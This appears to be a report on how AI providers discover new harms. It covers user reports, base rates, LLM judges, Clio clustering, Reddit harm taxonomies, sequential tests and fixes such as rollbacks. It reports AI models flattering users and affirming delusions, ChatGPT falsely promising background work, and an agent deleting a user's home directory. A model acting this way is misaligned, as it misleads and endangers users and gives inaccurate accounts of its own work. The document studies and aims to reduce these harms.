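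One of the first warnings came by email. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling messages from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this drew attention to "new behavior we hadn't seen before". Allan Brooks's emails about his delusions, by contrast, went to the support team and got generic replies. Neither his emails nor the March messages fit an existing category, but the March messages reached someone who could ask for an investigation anyway.

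A provider can set up a separate queue for unfamiliar complaints, with reviewers who stay on it even on busy days, rather than rely on users writing to its chief executive. Staff on the urgent queue apply written criteria within minutes or hours, while staff on the other queue might read fifty unusual complaints side by side once a week. They need permission to leave a case unclassified until similar ones turn up. Some complaints belong in both queues. If the man were still off his tablets, somebody should contact him today, and somebody else should find out why the model praised him.

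The queue for unfamiliar complaints will also collect gibberish, which fits no category either. Known severity is a poor way to sort this queue, for the reason above. Sorting by signs of a consequence outside the chat may work better, such as lost sleep, lost money, a hospital visit or nine days without treatment.

### One relevant report among 500,000

A filter that seems accurate can still pass mostly irrelevant ratings when relevant ones are rare. Suppose a service receives 500,000 negative ratings a day, and one of them concerns a serious harm that the provider would want to know about. A filter that catches 90% of relevant ratings and wrongly passes 1% of the rest would send reviewers about 5,000 irrelevant ratings a day. If a reviewer can read 200 ratings a day, the provider needs 25 reviewers, who will together find on average nine relevant ratings every ten days, or one for about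 every 5,600 they read.

If half the items in a test set were relevant, about 99% of what the filter passes would be relevant. For the same filter in the real queue, the figure is 0.018%, because relevant items are very rare there. This is the base-rate problem, and it means that a provider can't judge how useful a filter is without knowing how rare its target is.

Raising the filter's catch rate from 90% to 99% would find only one more relevant rating about every eleven days. Cutting its false pass rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the daily pile to about 500 items, which three reviewers could handle. A stricter filter usually misses more relevant ratings, but this matters less for discovering harms than for responding to emergencies. If the filter catches only 60% of relevant ratings and a harm produces one a day, the provider will still find the harm in an average of 1.7 days, compared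 with 1.1 days at a 90% catch rate. In the urgent queue, each missed item may involve a person in danger, so the looser filter may be worth the cost of 25 reviewers.

Real figures are scarce, but Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, gives some from the first weeks of OpenAI's image generator, when a small group of trusted users had made over 3 million images. Fewer than 0.05% of the downloaded or publicly shared images were flagged as possible violations of the content policy, and human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, that would be fewer than 1,500 flags and at most about 450 confirmed violations. False alarms made up at most about 0.035% of the downloaded or shared images, so this system flagged a far smaller share of harmless material than the imaginary filter does.

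These figures are from 2022 and describe a few invited users, so they are weak evidence about a mass-market product today. They also don't count violations that nobody flagged. "Confirmed" meant that a user had broken the rules, since OpenAI then deactivated the account. The 30% figure therefore doesn't measure the value of flags on other problems, such as a stereotyped picture produced in response to an innocent request. OpenAI had asked early users to flag problematic images too, and its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* credits their flags on biased images with helping to shape a later fix.

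### Reading what the filter rejected

The imaginary filter leaves about 495,000 ratings a day unread. The provider could hire a 26th reviewer to read 200 of them a day, picked at random. But the filter misses only one relevant rating every ten days, and the reviewer would expect to find one of these about every 68 years, so random reading is not a practical way to recover them.

A random sample is much better at finding a common harm that the filter can't recognise. Suppose one in 200 of the low-ranked ratings concerns praise for risky decisions, which is nearly 2,500 a day. The replies are warm and polite, so the filter gives all of them a low score, and the other 25 reviewers never see one. The 26th, who reads the random sample, will see one a day on average, and the chance of seeing none in a week is under 0.1%.

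Analysts can also use the sample to estimate how common the new harm is. Seven cases in 1,400 ratings suggest about 2,500 a day, though with so few cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000. Analysts have to count this sample separately from the filtered queue, because each sampled rating represents roughly 2,500 others, while each filtered one represents only itself. Adding the two together would make the new harm look trivial.

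Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument for public reporting. They write that it isn't practical for a company to examine every interaction, but it can use a small sample to estimate how often each kind of harm occurs. The reviewer still has to recognise the harm, though, and may dismiss a thumbs-down on a friendly reply as a sign that the user was in a bad mood.

### Language models as first readers

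A reviewer who handles 200 conversations in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, which isn't enough time to read a long one. According to Adler, Brooks's transcripts alone contained over a million words, which would take a reviewer about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

The number of such conversations may also be very large. The Observer's *AI Psychosis* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI has since said the estimate is uncertain and may change significantly. If staff reviewed one conversation per affected user each week, they would have 80,000 to read a day. That would take 400 reviewers, even if each read 200 a day, which is unrealistically fast. With 350 reviewers, the backlog would grow by 10,000 a day, reaching 300,000 within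 a month. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it detects these signs, and an anonymous member of its well-being advisory council told the Observer that the members don't know how the company arrived at the figure.

Language models can do much of the first reading. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used its reasoning models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain it. The models quoted their evidence and rated each problem's severity from 0 to 7. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec.

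Some of the problems they found would be hard to spot in a single reply. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages with much the same offer to continue, until the user told it to stop. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data without making clear whether it should remove whole rows. ChatGPT assumed it should and offered no backup. The code looked fine until the user ran it and reported that all the data was gone.

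A third user waited for hours because ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do. The judge detected this from contradictions between ChatGPT's promises, which resemble the false promises it made to Brooks. The result is encouraging because the Gemini model in the Stanford study of chat logs was very poor at recognising when a chatbot misrepresented its abilities. But Sheahan chose her examples to illustrate the method, so they don't show how often the judges miss such cases.

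OpenAI also tested the judges against labels from human experts. GPT-5 was better than the older o3 at separating real problems from false alarms and at rating severity, and o3 was better than o1 at both. Sheahan concludes that models from only a year earlier weren't capable enough for this work. All three models are now old, so current ones may well do better.

The test deliberately contained a higher share of bad behaviour than real traffic does. That is a sensible way to compare judges, but it doesn't solve the base-rate problem. A judge that is right about most of its flags in the test may be wrong about most of them in real conversations.

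Selecting conversations in which the user's mood worsens also leaves out happy users, including those who gave Claude a thumbs up while it distorted their beliefs. The method can find a few problems that users don't complain about, since Sheahan reports that some of those the judges found appeared to be imperceptible to the users. But it selects only conversations that show some sign of distress. One judge caught a user's suspicious request for a gift card only because the user's pleas for money sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

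As a check, the judges compared three versions of ChatGPT and, without instructions on what to look for, found differences that people already knew about, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o. This is good evidence that they detect real patterns, but weaker evidence that they would recognise a harm nobody has described. A judge trained much like the chatbot could miss the same problems and fail to flag a gushing reply. People should therefore read some of the conversations the judge rejects, for the same reason they sample the filter's rejects.

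### When reviewers disagree

Human reviewers also disagree with one another, and simple percentages of agreement understate how much. Suppose two reviewers each mark 10% of reports as harmful. If both marked at random, they would still agree on 82% of reports, mostly because both had marked the report harmless. If they agree on 90%, that is 8 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, or 44%. Statisticians call this corrected figure kappa.

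A provider can require two reviewers to agree before it dismisses a report. If each wrongly dismisses one serious report in five, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will wrongly dismiss only one in 25. But both reviewers have read the same guidelines, so they will tend to make the same mistake when the guidelines don't mention the harm. In the urgent queue, the second review is probably worth the extra time.

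Disagreement between reviewers is also useful for finding new harms. If one reviewer files an output that praises a user for stopping their tablets under "medical advice" and another files it under "tone", the category list may have no good place for it. A manager who keeps only one label loses that information, so the record should keep both.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI has faced intense scrutiny over one of its review decisions since a mass shooting in Canada. The case shows what can happen to an urgent case after software flags it and people read it. It offers little evidence about how to discover new harms, because violence has always been on the company's list of harms.

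OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company's systems detected the suspect's account in June 2025, and that the company banned it for breaking the usage policy but didn't refer her to the police. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reports that she opened a second account after the ban. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the 18-year-old suspect killed eight people and wounded about 25 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself.

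The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting on the internal debate. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the police. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the activity did not meet the company's threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

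Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that people present at the shooting filed thirty complaints in a federal court in San Francisco on 2 September. The complaints allege that OpenAI's leaders put the company's public image ahead of public safety.

Altman apologised to the town in April 2026. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the authorities. OpenAI also told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its revised guidelines, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called this "cold comfort".

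If this is what happened, the software found the account and some of the staff who discussed it recognised the danger, but the case did not pass the threshold for calling the police. That threshold required an "imminent" threat, which is hard to establish from a chat. The attack came eight months later, so a careful reviewer in June could have applied the rule correctly and still not called the police, even with more colleagues or a better classifier.

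In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI keeps the words "imminent and credible" but says the criteria are flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that the statement doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge, and that OpenAI published it the day before seven lawsuits from victims' families became public.

A lower threshold would have drawbacks too. Edelson PC's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by a law firm that has sued OpenAI, cites the company's argument that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. The argument is reasonable. If one in 1,000 equally alarming accounts belonged to a future attacker, referring them all would send the police to 999 other people. Outsiders can't tell whether the real ratio is close to that, because OpenAI's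 statement doesn't give the number of accounts it flags, bans or refers. They also don't hear about similar accounts that led to nothing, since the Tumbler Ridge account became public only because of the attack that followed.

The ban closed an account but did not keep the user away. OpenAI now says it tries to ban a user's other accounts and stop the user from opening new ones.

### False and coordinated reports

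Some reports are dishonest. A group that dislikes a chatbot's answers on abortion might arrange for thousands of people to report them as harmful, or a bored user might report everything. Providers have one advantage over social media companies here, because they can check their own logs to see whether the model wrote the reply and what the user typed to get it. This lets them identify forged screenshots and see when someone spent an hour provoking a genuine reply.

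An account's whole record reveals more than a single message. Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 online in 2022 and hoped to improve it through users' feedback. Its researchers compared methods that judged each message separately with methods that judged each user, and found that judging users generally worked better because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly. OpenAI takes a similar approach to scams and influence campaigns. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* quotes the company as saying that it looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

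Filtering by user can also discard reports of new problems. Some of the people who exposed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 were deliberately trying to get dangerous replies, and a system that scored users for trustworthiness might have ignored them. People also copy each other's experiments when a model really has changed, so a sudden surge of similar reports doesn't prove there is a campaign. It's safer to count such a cluster once, record its size and have someone try the prompt.

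### Privacy and the people who read

Someone who reports a single reply may not expect a stranger to read the rest of the chat, or chats from last month. Yet step 2 of the procedure depends on reviewers reading this history, and they would miss slow harms without it. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. For the AI judges, it used only conversations from people whose settings let it use their data to improve its models. This rule is fair, but the people who opt out may be the ones who confide most, and their problems would be missing from the results.

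A provider can reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers a summary first and opening the transcript only when the summary isn't enough, though a summary may leave out the sentence that mattered. OpenAI similarly limits what it shares with parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. They can't read the teenager's chats, but in rare cases the company may notify them if its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. It then tells them only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe.

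Reviewers also need protection. Narayanan and Kapoor describe moderation as often traumatic, and say that moderators across the industry are underpaid and undervalued. Better filters can make the work harder to bear. The 25 reviewers in the imaginary queue spend most of their day on harmless complaints, while a reviewer of DALL·E 2's flags in 2022 would have found a real violation in about three of every ten images. If a provider improves its filter without changing its targets, each reviewer will still read 200 items a day, but far more of them will involve abuse, threats or suicide. The provider could lower the daily quota as the filter improves, blur images until the reviewer chooses to look, and rotate people between the urgent queue and the random sample.

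## How do many reports become a new category of harm?

Reviewers who read complaints one at a time can miss that several of them describe the same problem. Analysts can find such patterns mainly by grouping complaints with similar meanings, which may reveal a problem nobody has named, or by counting how often a named problem comes up and looking for a rise. Neither method shows what caused a pattern, so investigators have to check it before adding a category to the taxonomy.

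### From Reddit posts to a list of harms

Rowe and colleagues built their taxonomy by grouping reports. They collected 5.7 million posts written in 1,000 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) between January 2025 and June 2026. They used an inexpensive Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to do most of the reading in six steps.

1. Filter. The model kept about 575,000 posts that described a harm from AI or real distress about one. The researchers excluded comments and any post under 50 words, so a screenshot with a one-line caption would not get in.
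2. Summarise. The model recorded details such as who was harmed and how serious the author thought it was, then described the harm in two or three sentences.
3. Extract. It drew short phrases from each summary, such as "API token leaks" and "sycophancy and excessive agreement". The average post yielded 4.89 of these concepts.
4. Merge. It combined similar concepts, 200 at a time, in repeated rounds that left about 43,000.
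5. Organise. The researchers ranked the merged concepts by number of posts and put the top 20,000 into a single prompt. The model arranged them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories and wrote the definitions.
6. Assign. The model went back to the full posts and gave each one every label that it was at least 70% certain applied.

The computing cost about $3,500 in total, so a provider could afford to repeat the process often. The researchers didn't give the model an existing taxonomy, because they wanted the categories to come from the posts. But the model has probably seen several taxonomies in its training data, so its categories may be less independent than they look.

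Step 5 is a serious weakness for finding new harms because it discards more than half of the merged concepts, starting with the rarest, and a new harm is usually rare at first. The researchers found posts on topics such as AI welfare, but too few to include those topics in the taxonomy.

A well-known harm can also disappear. The model extracted "sycophancy and excessive agreement" as a concept, but none of the 47 subcategory definitions mentions flattery or agreement. The closest is probably the definition for severe mental health crises, which refers to "unmonitored emotional validation". A developer relying on this list would see that people were in crisis but could easily overlook the flattery that contributed to it.

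### How much the filter missed

Two researchers checked the filter on 100 posts, 50 it had kept and 50 it had rejected. They reported a recall of 0.97, meaning the filter had kept 97% of the sampled posts that were really about AI harms. This figure is too high for the whole collection, because the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it kept.

| | Posts checked | About an AI harm | Posts in the whole collection | Estimated number about an AI harm |
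|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 50 | 35 | 575,000 | 402,000 |
| Rejected | 50 | 1 | 5,180,000 | 104,000 |

In the sample, the filter kept 35 of the 36 relevant posts. The one it missed was among 50 rejected posts, a rate of 2%. At that rate, it missed about 104,000 relevant posts among the 5.18 million it rejected from the whole collection. It kept 402,000 of the 506,000 relevant posts, so its recall was roughly 80%.

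Even that estimate is rough, because it depends on a single post. With one miss in 50 rejected posts, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 0.05% and 10.6%, so recall could be between 42% and 99%. If the researchers had read 2,000 rejected posts and found 40 misses, the range for recall would have narrowed to about 74% to 84%.

Losing a fifth of the posts could matter because the losses may not be random. The researchers told the filter to exclude posts that didn't explicitly mention an AI tool, which could remove posts by people who hadn't realised that AI was involved.

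Of the posts the filter kept, 30%, or about 172,000, were not about AI harms. The researchers accepted this to avoid discarding unusual accounts of harm, and relied on later steps to remove the irrelevant posts.

### What the Reddit list added

The researchers compared their list with the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy. They judged that it covered 13 fully and eight partly. It missed the concentration of power, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. These gaps make sense because Reddit users mostly write about their own lives. The model labelled over 70% of the posts as describing harm to the person posting. Few people can trace a change in the distribution of power to a particular chatbot.

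Rowe and colleagues also name several harms that they found on Reddit but not in the MIT taxonomy:

- unfair treatment of gig workers by the algorithms that assign their jobs and set their pay
- the use of people's data for training without their consent
- the extra work that employees face when managers adopt AI too early
- grief over discontinued AI companions

Three of these four subcategories look like finer divisions of harms that MIT already lists. In the researchers' comparison table, the subcategories for gig work, training data and exaggerated claims about AI all appear beside MIT subdomains. The one for gig work is beside a subdomain on inequality and worsening jobs, and the one for exaggerated claims includes many of the workplace complaints. Only the subcategory for companion grief has no MIT counterpart in the table.

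Finer divisions can still be useful. The Reddit list divides privacy violations into four kinds, and each suggests a different remedy. One user had deleted their therapy-like chats with a chatbot and was terrified that they would leak anyway. Clear rules about deletion would help that person, but not another user, who found that app updates kept reversing their privacy settings.

The model assigned 8,477 posts, about 1.5% of the total, to companion grief. One user, who had talked to a model for six months, described a grief that "lives in a little corner of my heart". More than half of the posts came from three subreddits. The number of posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller peaks coincided with changes at Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters.

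The researchers say the effects of these changes were visible in their data within days. The effects did appear in posts that quickly, but the researchers built the category later, from all 18 months of data. A fairer test of speed would be to run the method only on posts up to the end of August 2025 and see whether it produces the category.

Posts about AI agents that act without permission rose steeply in early 2026. In one, a user came back to find that an agent had deleted their home directory. Use of agents was growing quickly at the time, so the rise is plausible, but the choice of subreddits may exaggerate it. The researchers picked the 1,000 subreddits with the highest share of AI-harm posts in May and June 2026, the last two months of the study period. A subreddit with many such posts in early 2025 but few by May 2026 might have been left out.

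People also found the categories hard to apply. Two researchers judged whether all, some or none of the model's labels were right for each of 60 posts. They agreed on 71.7% of the posts before discussing their differences. After discussion, they judged 89.2% of the labels correct, though this doesn't account for labels the model missed. They blamed this difficulty on vague posts and blurred boundaries between harms. Reviewers at a busy company may well disagree more often than these two researchers did.

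### Grouping every chat

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) groups conversations whether or not anyone has complained about them. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Software turns the answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. K-means then sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups. It starts with a centre for each group, assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A model then gives each group a title and a summary, and arranges the groups under broader headings.

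The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Recognising an unfamiliar harm is harder than sorting chats by topic, so the test is weaker evidence that Clio can do it. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can find problems that no user would report. It revealed a network of automated accounts that were using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. The people behind the accounts were getting what they wanted, and no single conversation showed the pattern. Anthropic banned the accounts.

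On the other hand, Clio might separate conversations that belong together. If it grouped chats by task, it would put a chat with someone who had stopped their medication under health, and one with someone who got angry about a request for directions under relationships. The users who complained about these replies in April 2025 had already noticed that the replies all contained praise. Analysts could have Clio answer a different question about each chat, such as how the chatbot responded to the user's decisions, but they would first have to suspect a problem with those responses.

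Clio's privacy rules can also hide a new harm. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations, so that nobody can identify the people in it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on Clio's privacy, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a group. On the imaginary chatbot service, where one conversation in 200,000 is harmful, a sample of a million conversations would contain about five cases, and Clio would discard them even if it had grouped them perfectly. The sample would need 10 million conversations to be likely to contain around 50 cases. Running Clio on that many would cost about $4,900 at the rate above. A large provider could easily afford that, but Clio would still discard the first few cases of a rare harm.

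### Comparing how often a problem comes up

Once a problem has a name, analysts can count reports of it. In drug safety, they often measure disproportionality by comparing the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share for other drugs.

The same method works for versions of a model. Suppose 30 of 10,000 user reports about a new version mention that it praised a dangerous decision, compared with 20 of 40,000 reports about the old version.

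(30 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (20 ÷ 40,000) = 0.3% ÷ 0.05% = 6

The complaint makes up a share of reports six times as large for the new version as for the old one, even though the raw counts of 30 and 20 are similar. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 3.4 to 10.6. If the reports were independent and the complaint were equally common for both versions, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a billion times.

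A ratio of 6 is a signal, but it doesn't prove that the new version behaves worse. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about chatbots that praise dangerous decisions just after the new version comes out. Readers who would have ignored such a reply now recognise it and know they can report it. If the story makes them six times as likely to report it, the ratio will be 6 even though the new version behaves exactly like the old one.

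If some people still use the old version, analysts can check whether a rise in complaints comes from publicity or from a fault in the new version. Publicity should raise complaints about both versions, while a fault in the new version should raise complaints only about that one. So it helps to compare reports on the two versions from the same week, rather than this month's reports on the new version with last year's on the old.

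The ratio also depends on what else people complain about. If the new version had an outage that brought in 90,000 complaints about error messages, the 30 mentions would be 0.03% of the reports. The ratio would fall from 6 to 0.6, and the problem would seem to have become rarer. Fixing an unrelated bug raises the ratio, because it removes other complaints. Analysts should therefore recalculate the ratio without complaints about outages and other common problems.

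American regulators monitor vaccines in a similar way. Dai and colleagues describe how a side effect that people report more often than a baseline rate can prompt further research and a public notice.

### Testing as the reports arrive

An analyst who recalculates the ratio every morning will eventually get a high one by luck. A sequential test limits the chance of such a false alarm, however often the analyst checks. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) adapts these tests to find groups that a system harms more than others.

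The test looks for a group that accounts for more than its share of reports. The analyst first chooses a factor, β, that sets how large the excess must be. If the new version of the model handles 20% of all conversations and β is 2, the test looks for evidence that the new version accounts for more than 40% of the complaints about dangerous praise.

One form of the test works like a series of bets. The new version starts with a score of 1. If the analyst bets half the score on each complaint, a complaint about the new version multiplies the score by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), or 1.3, and a complaint about the old version multiplies it by 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8. If exactly 40% of complaints are about the new version, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. The chance of the score ever reaching 10 is then at most 10%, by a theorem called Ville's inequality.

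In the example, 30 of the 50 complaints were about the new version. The score ends at 1.3³⁰ × 0.8²⁰, or about 30, and the test raises an alarm. The published method also adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

Testing many groups at once makes a false alarm more likely, so the required score has to be higher. With 29 groups, a group's score must reach 290 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%. At the same proportions, that would take about 83 complaints, compared with about 34 when testing only one group.

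An alarm means that a group is over-represented among the reports. To learn whether it is also harmed more often, Dai and colleagues break the excess into two parts:

*share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting*

Relative risk is how often the group suffers the harm compared with the average user. Relative reporting is how many reports the group sends per case of harm, compared with the average. If a group sends 1.75 times its share of reports, and the analyst is confident that its relative reporting is no higher than 1.25, its relative risk must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4.

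The method therefore needs information the reports don't contain. The analyst must know each group's share of users, which is easy for model versions but hard for, say, people with a history of psychosis. The analyst must also set a limit on differences in reporting, which is largely a matter of judgement. The basic version assumes the reports are independent. That assumption fails when one viral post prompts hundreds of people to complain, although the researchers say other forms of the test can relax it.

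To see how quickly the method would have worked, the researchers replayed reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports. It would have raised the alarm between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the version and on β. Later studies confirmed that young men were at the greatest risk.

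For the second trial, Dai and colleagues took data on 183,000 people whom three large American lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019, and simulated who would complain. They wanted to find groups that lenders often refused despite healthy finances. In nearly every setting, the first group to trigger an alarm had a true risk about 1.5 to 2 times the average.

In one setting, though, the fastest version of the test flagged groups whose risk was on average only 1.05 times the overall average. The researchers had made people with weaker finances more likely to complain, so many of the reports came from people who hadn't suffered the harm. With the same pattern of complaints, the betting version flagged groups whose risk was on average 1.71 times the overall average, but it needed an average of 1,688 reports instead of 271. A provider that acts on the fastest version's alarm may investigate a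 group whose risk is barely above average.

In both trials the researchers knew which harm to look for. They suggest that an administrator could have learned from doctors' case studies in early 2021 to watch for myocarditis. The test found who was suffering from it but wouldn't have discovered the condition itself.

The method could still help to find a new way that a known harm arises, because the groups don't have to be kinds of people. The researchers give the example of batches of a medicine, where an alarm might reveal a manufacturing fault. A chatbot provider could group reports by language, conversation length or whether the memory feature was on. If Microsoft had grouped complaints about Bing's rudeness by conversation length in February 2023, very long chats would probably have stood out quickly.

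### Checking that the pattern is real

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), Cabrera, Druck and colleagues explain why even many matching complaints aren't enough. They studied "failure reports", in which people describe how or why a model went wrong, and built Deblinder, a tool that helps developers explore them.

For the main test, the researchers trained a model to detect whether people in photographs were wearing glasses. It was more than 99% accurate. They showed some of its mistakes to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and collected 163 explanations. Deblinder mapped the key phrases from these explanations, placing related words such as "frames" and "rims" close together and showing common phrases in larger type.

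Suppose several workers blame clear frames for a model's mistakes. The reports cover only mistakes, so the model may still be right about most people with clear frames. The mistakes might also have another cause, such as everyone in those photographs wearing their glasses low on the face. Deblinder lets developers check the first possibility by finding more pictures of people in clear glasses and seeing how often the model fails, and the second by darkening the frames in one picture and seeing whether the answer changes.

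Cabrera and colleagues report that ten people with machine learning experience used the tool to find consistent failures and evidence to support them. Retraining the model on more pictures of the kinds it got wrong also improved it. But the workers saw only photographs that the researchers already knew the model had misjudged, so the study is better evidence that developers can learn from explanations than that users can spot the failures. The ten participants also thought the method would suit only systems whose inputs and outputs ordinary people can see and understand. Most chatbot replies meet that condition, but the work an agent does out of sight is less likely to.

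The same checks work for chatbots. An investigator looking into a report that a chatbot praised a user for stopping medication would first try to reproduce the reply. Because a model's answers vary, the investigator would send the same message many times, with the same version, system prompt and memory if possible. Failing to reproduce the reply doesn't prove that the user was wrong. When Moore and colleagues replayed real conversations with GPT-4o, it produced far fewer delusional replies than the original product had.

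The investigator would then look for counterexamples. If the model tends to flatter users, it should also praise people who say they will lend their savings to a stranger or drive home drunk. If it praised 60 of 100 people who had stopped their medication, but only two of 100 who had made some other reckless decision, flattery would be the wrong explanation. The fault would be in how the model handles medicine, and a new category for flattery would lead developers to work on the wrong problem.

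Some harms can't be reproduced by prompting a model. Grief over a withdrawn companion, for example, comes from the withdrawal rather than from an answer. Investigators would need other evidence, such as interviews with the people affected and complaints that follow the dates of withdrawals, as they did on Reddit.

Next, the investigator would estimate how common the behaviour is, using a random sample of conversations. Suppose a classifier flags 200 conversations out of 100,000, and reviewers confirm 120 of them. This suggests a rate of 0.12%. But if the reviewers read 1,000 conversations that the classifier rejected and find two more cases, the classifier has probably missed about 200 in all, which raises the estimate to 0.32%.

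Finally, someone has to define the new category by its mechanism, effect and boundary. Rowe and colleagues told their model to include all three. In its definition of companion grief, the mechanism is an update, withdrawal or ban that erases a character or the history of a relationship. The effect is grief, depression and a sense of abandonment. The boundary excludes ordinary loss of data, because the injury depends on the user's attachment to the character. A provider can test a definition by having two reviewers apply it to the same fifty borderline cases. If they often disagree, the boundary needs revision.

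### When a cluster deserves its own category

The best reason to create a category is that it would change how people test for a harm or fix it. If grief over a withdrawn AI companion stayed under overreliance, the obvious remedy would be to discourage people from becoming attached. A separate category would suggest other remedies, such as warning users before a companion is withdrawn and letting them export old chats. If a proposed category would lead to the same tests and fixes as an existing one, it is probably only a new example of the existing category.

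The number of posts is a much weaker reason to create a category. The largest category on the Reddit list is user frustration, with nearly 260,000 posts, almost 100,000 of them about minor annoyances. The subcategory for severe mental health crises and self-harm has only 5,393 posts, so a 10,000-post minimum would exclude it while keeping the minor annoyances.

A cluster of reports should come from several independent people. In the study of doctors' comments on an AI scribe, one specialist seemed to have written most of a group of comments about sleep medicine. The problems may have been real, but one person's repeated comments can make a personal concern look general. Counting people instead of messages avoids this. For a severe harm, two or three well-documented cases from unconnected people might be enough to justify a provisional category.

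A new way of causing a known harm, such as flattery that leads someone to stop treatment, may need only a subcategory or a tag that reviewers can add to any category, rather than a new category.

With too many categories, reviewers disagree more because the distinctions are finer, and the counts become too small to compare. If a provider split the 30 complaints about the new version evenly among six subcategories, each would have only five, and a rise in any of them would be hard to tell from chance. Tags are safer than subcategories because analysts can still count all the complaints together.

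A provider that isn't sure about a cluster can give it a temporary name and set a date to review it again. It should keep the original complaints, since reviewers may later need to merge the category with another or divide it differently. Reviewers should also keep reading complaints that don't fit any category. The model labeled 21,629 Reddit posts "Other", more than twice as many as it assigned to companion grief.

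## How do the findings change tests, safeguards and models?

A provider that has confirmed a new category of harm can withdraw a model or limit the product, write a policy, add an evaluation, train a classifier to detect the harm, or retrain the model. These responses take from hours to months, and any of them can break something that worked. Mental-health harms are the best-documented example, because OpenAI has published several accounts of its changes since 2025 and outsiders have tested the results.

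### Rollbacks and product limits

Restoring an earlier model is usually the fastest fix. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. But a rollback also removes any improvements in the update, and it can't fix a fault that the older version already had. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, released almost a year before the flattering update, and found that it treated a user's delusions as true in a long conversation.

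A provider can also keep the model and change the product around it. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By 28 September it was testing this. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responding to "strong reactions" from GPT-4o users. The system could send a single message to a different model in the middle of a chat, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

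For someone who treats GPT-4o as a companion, this means the companion's manner may change just as the conversation becomes personal. Reddit users had described grief over such changes, so a safeguard against one harm may cause a milder form of that grief.

### A written policy

A small team can draft a policy in days, but the model will behave as before until somebody tests or trains it against the new rule. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released an update that made its model flatter users.

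OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes additions to the Model Spec. Under these additions, the model should respect users' real-world relationships, avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, respond safely to signs of delusion or mania, and notice indirect signs of suicide risk. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

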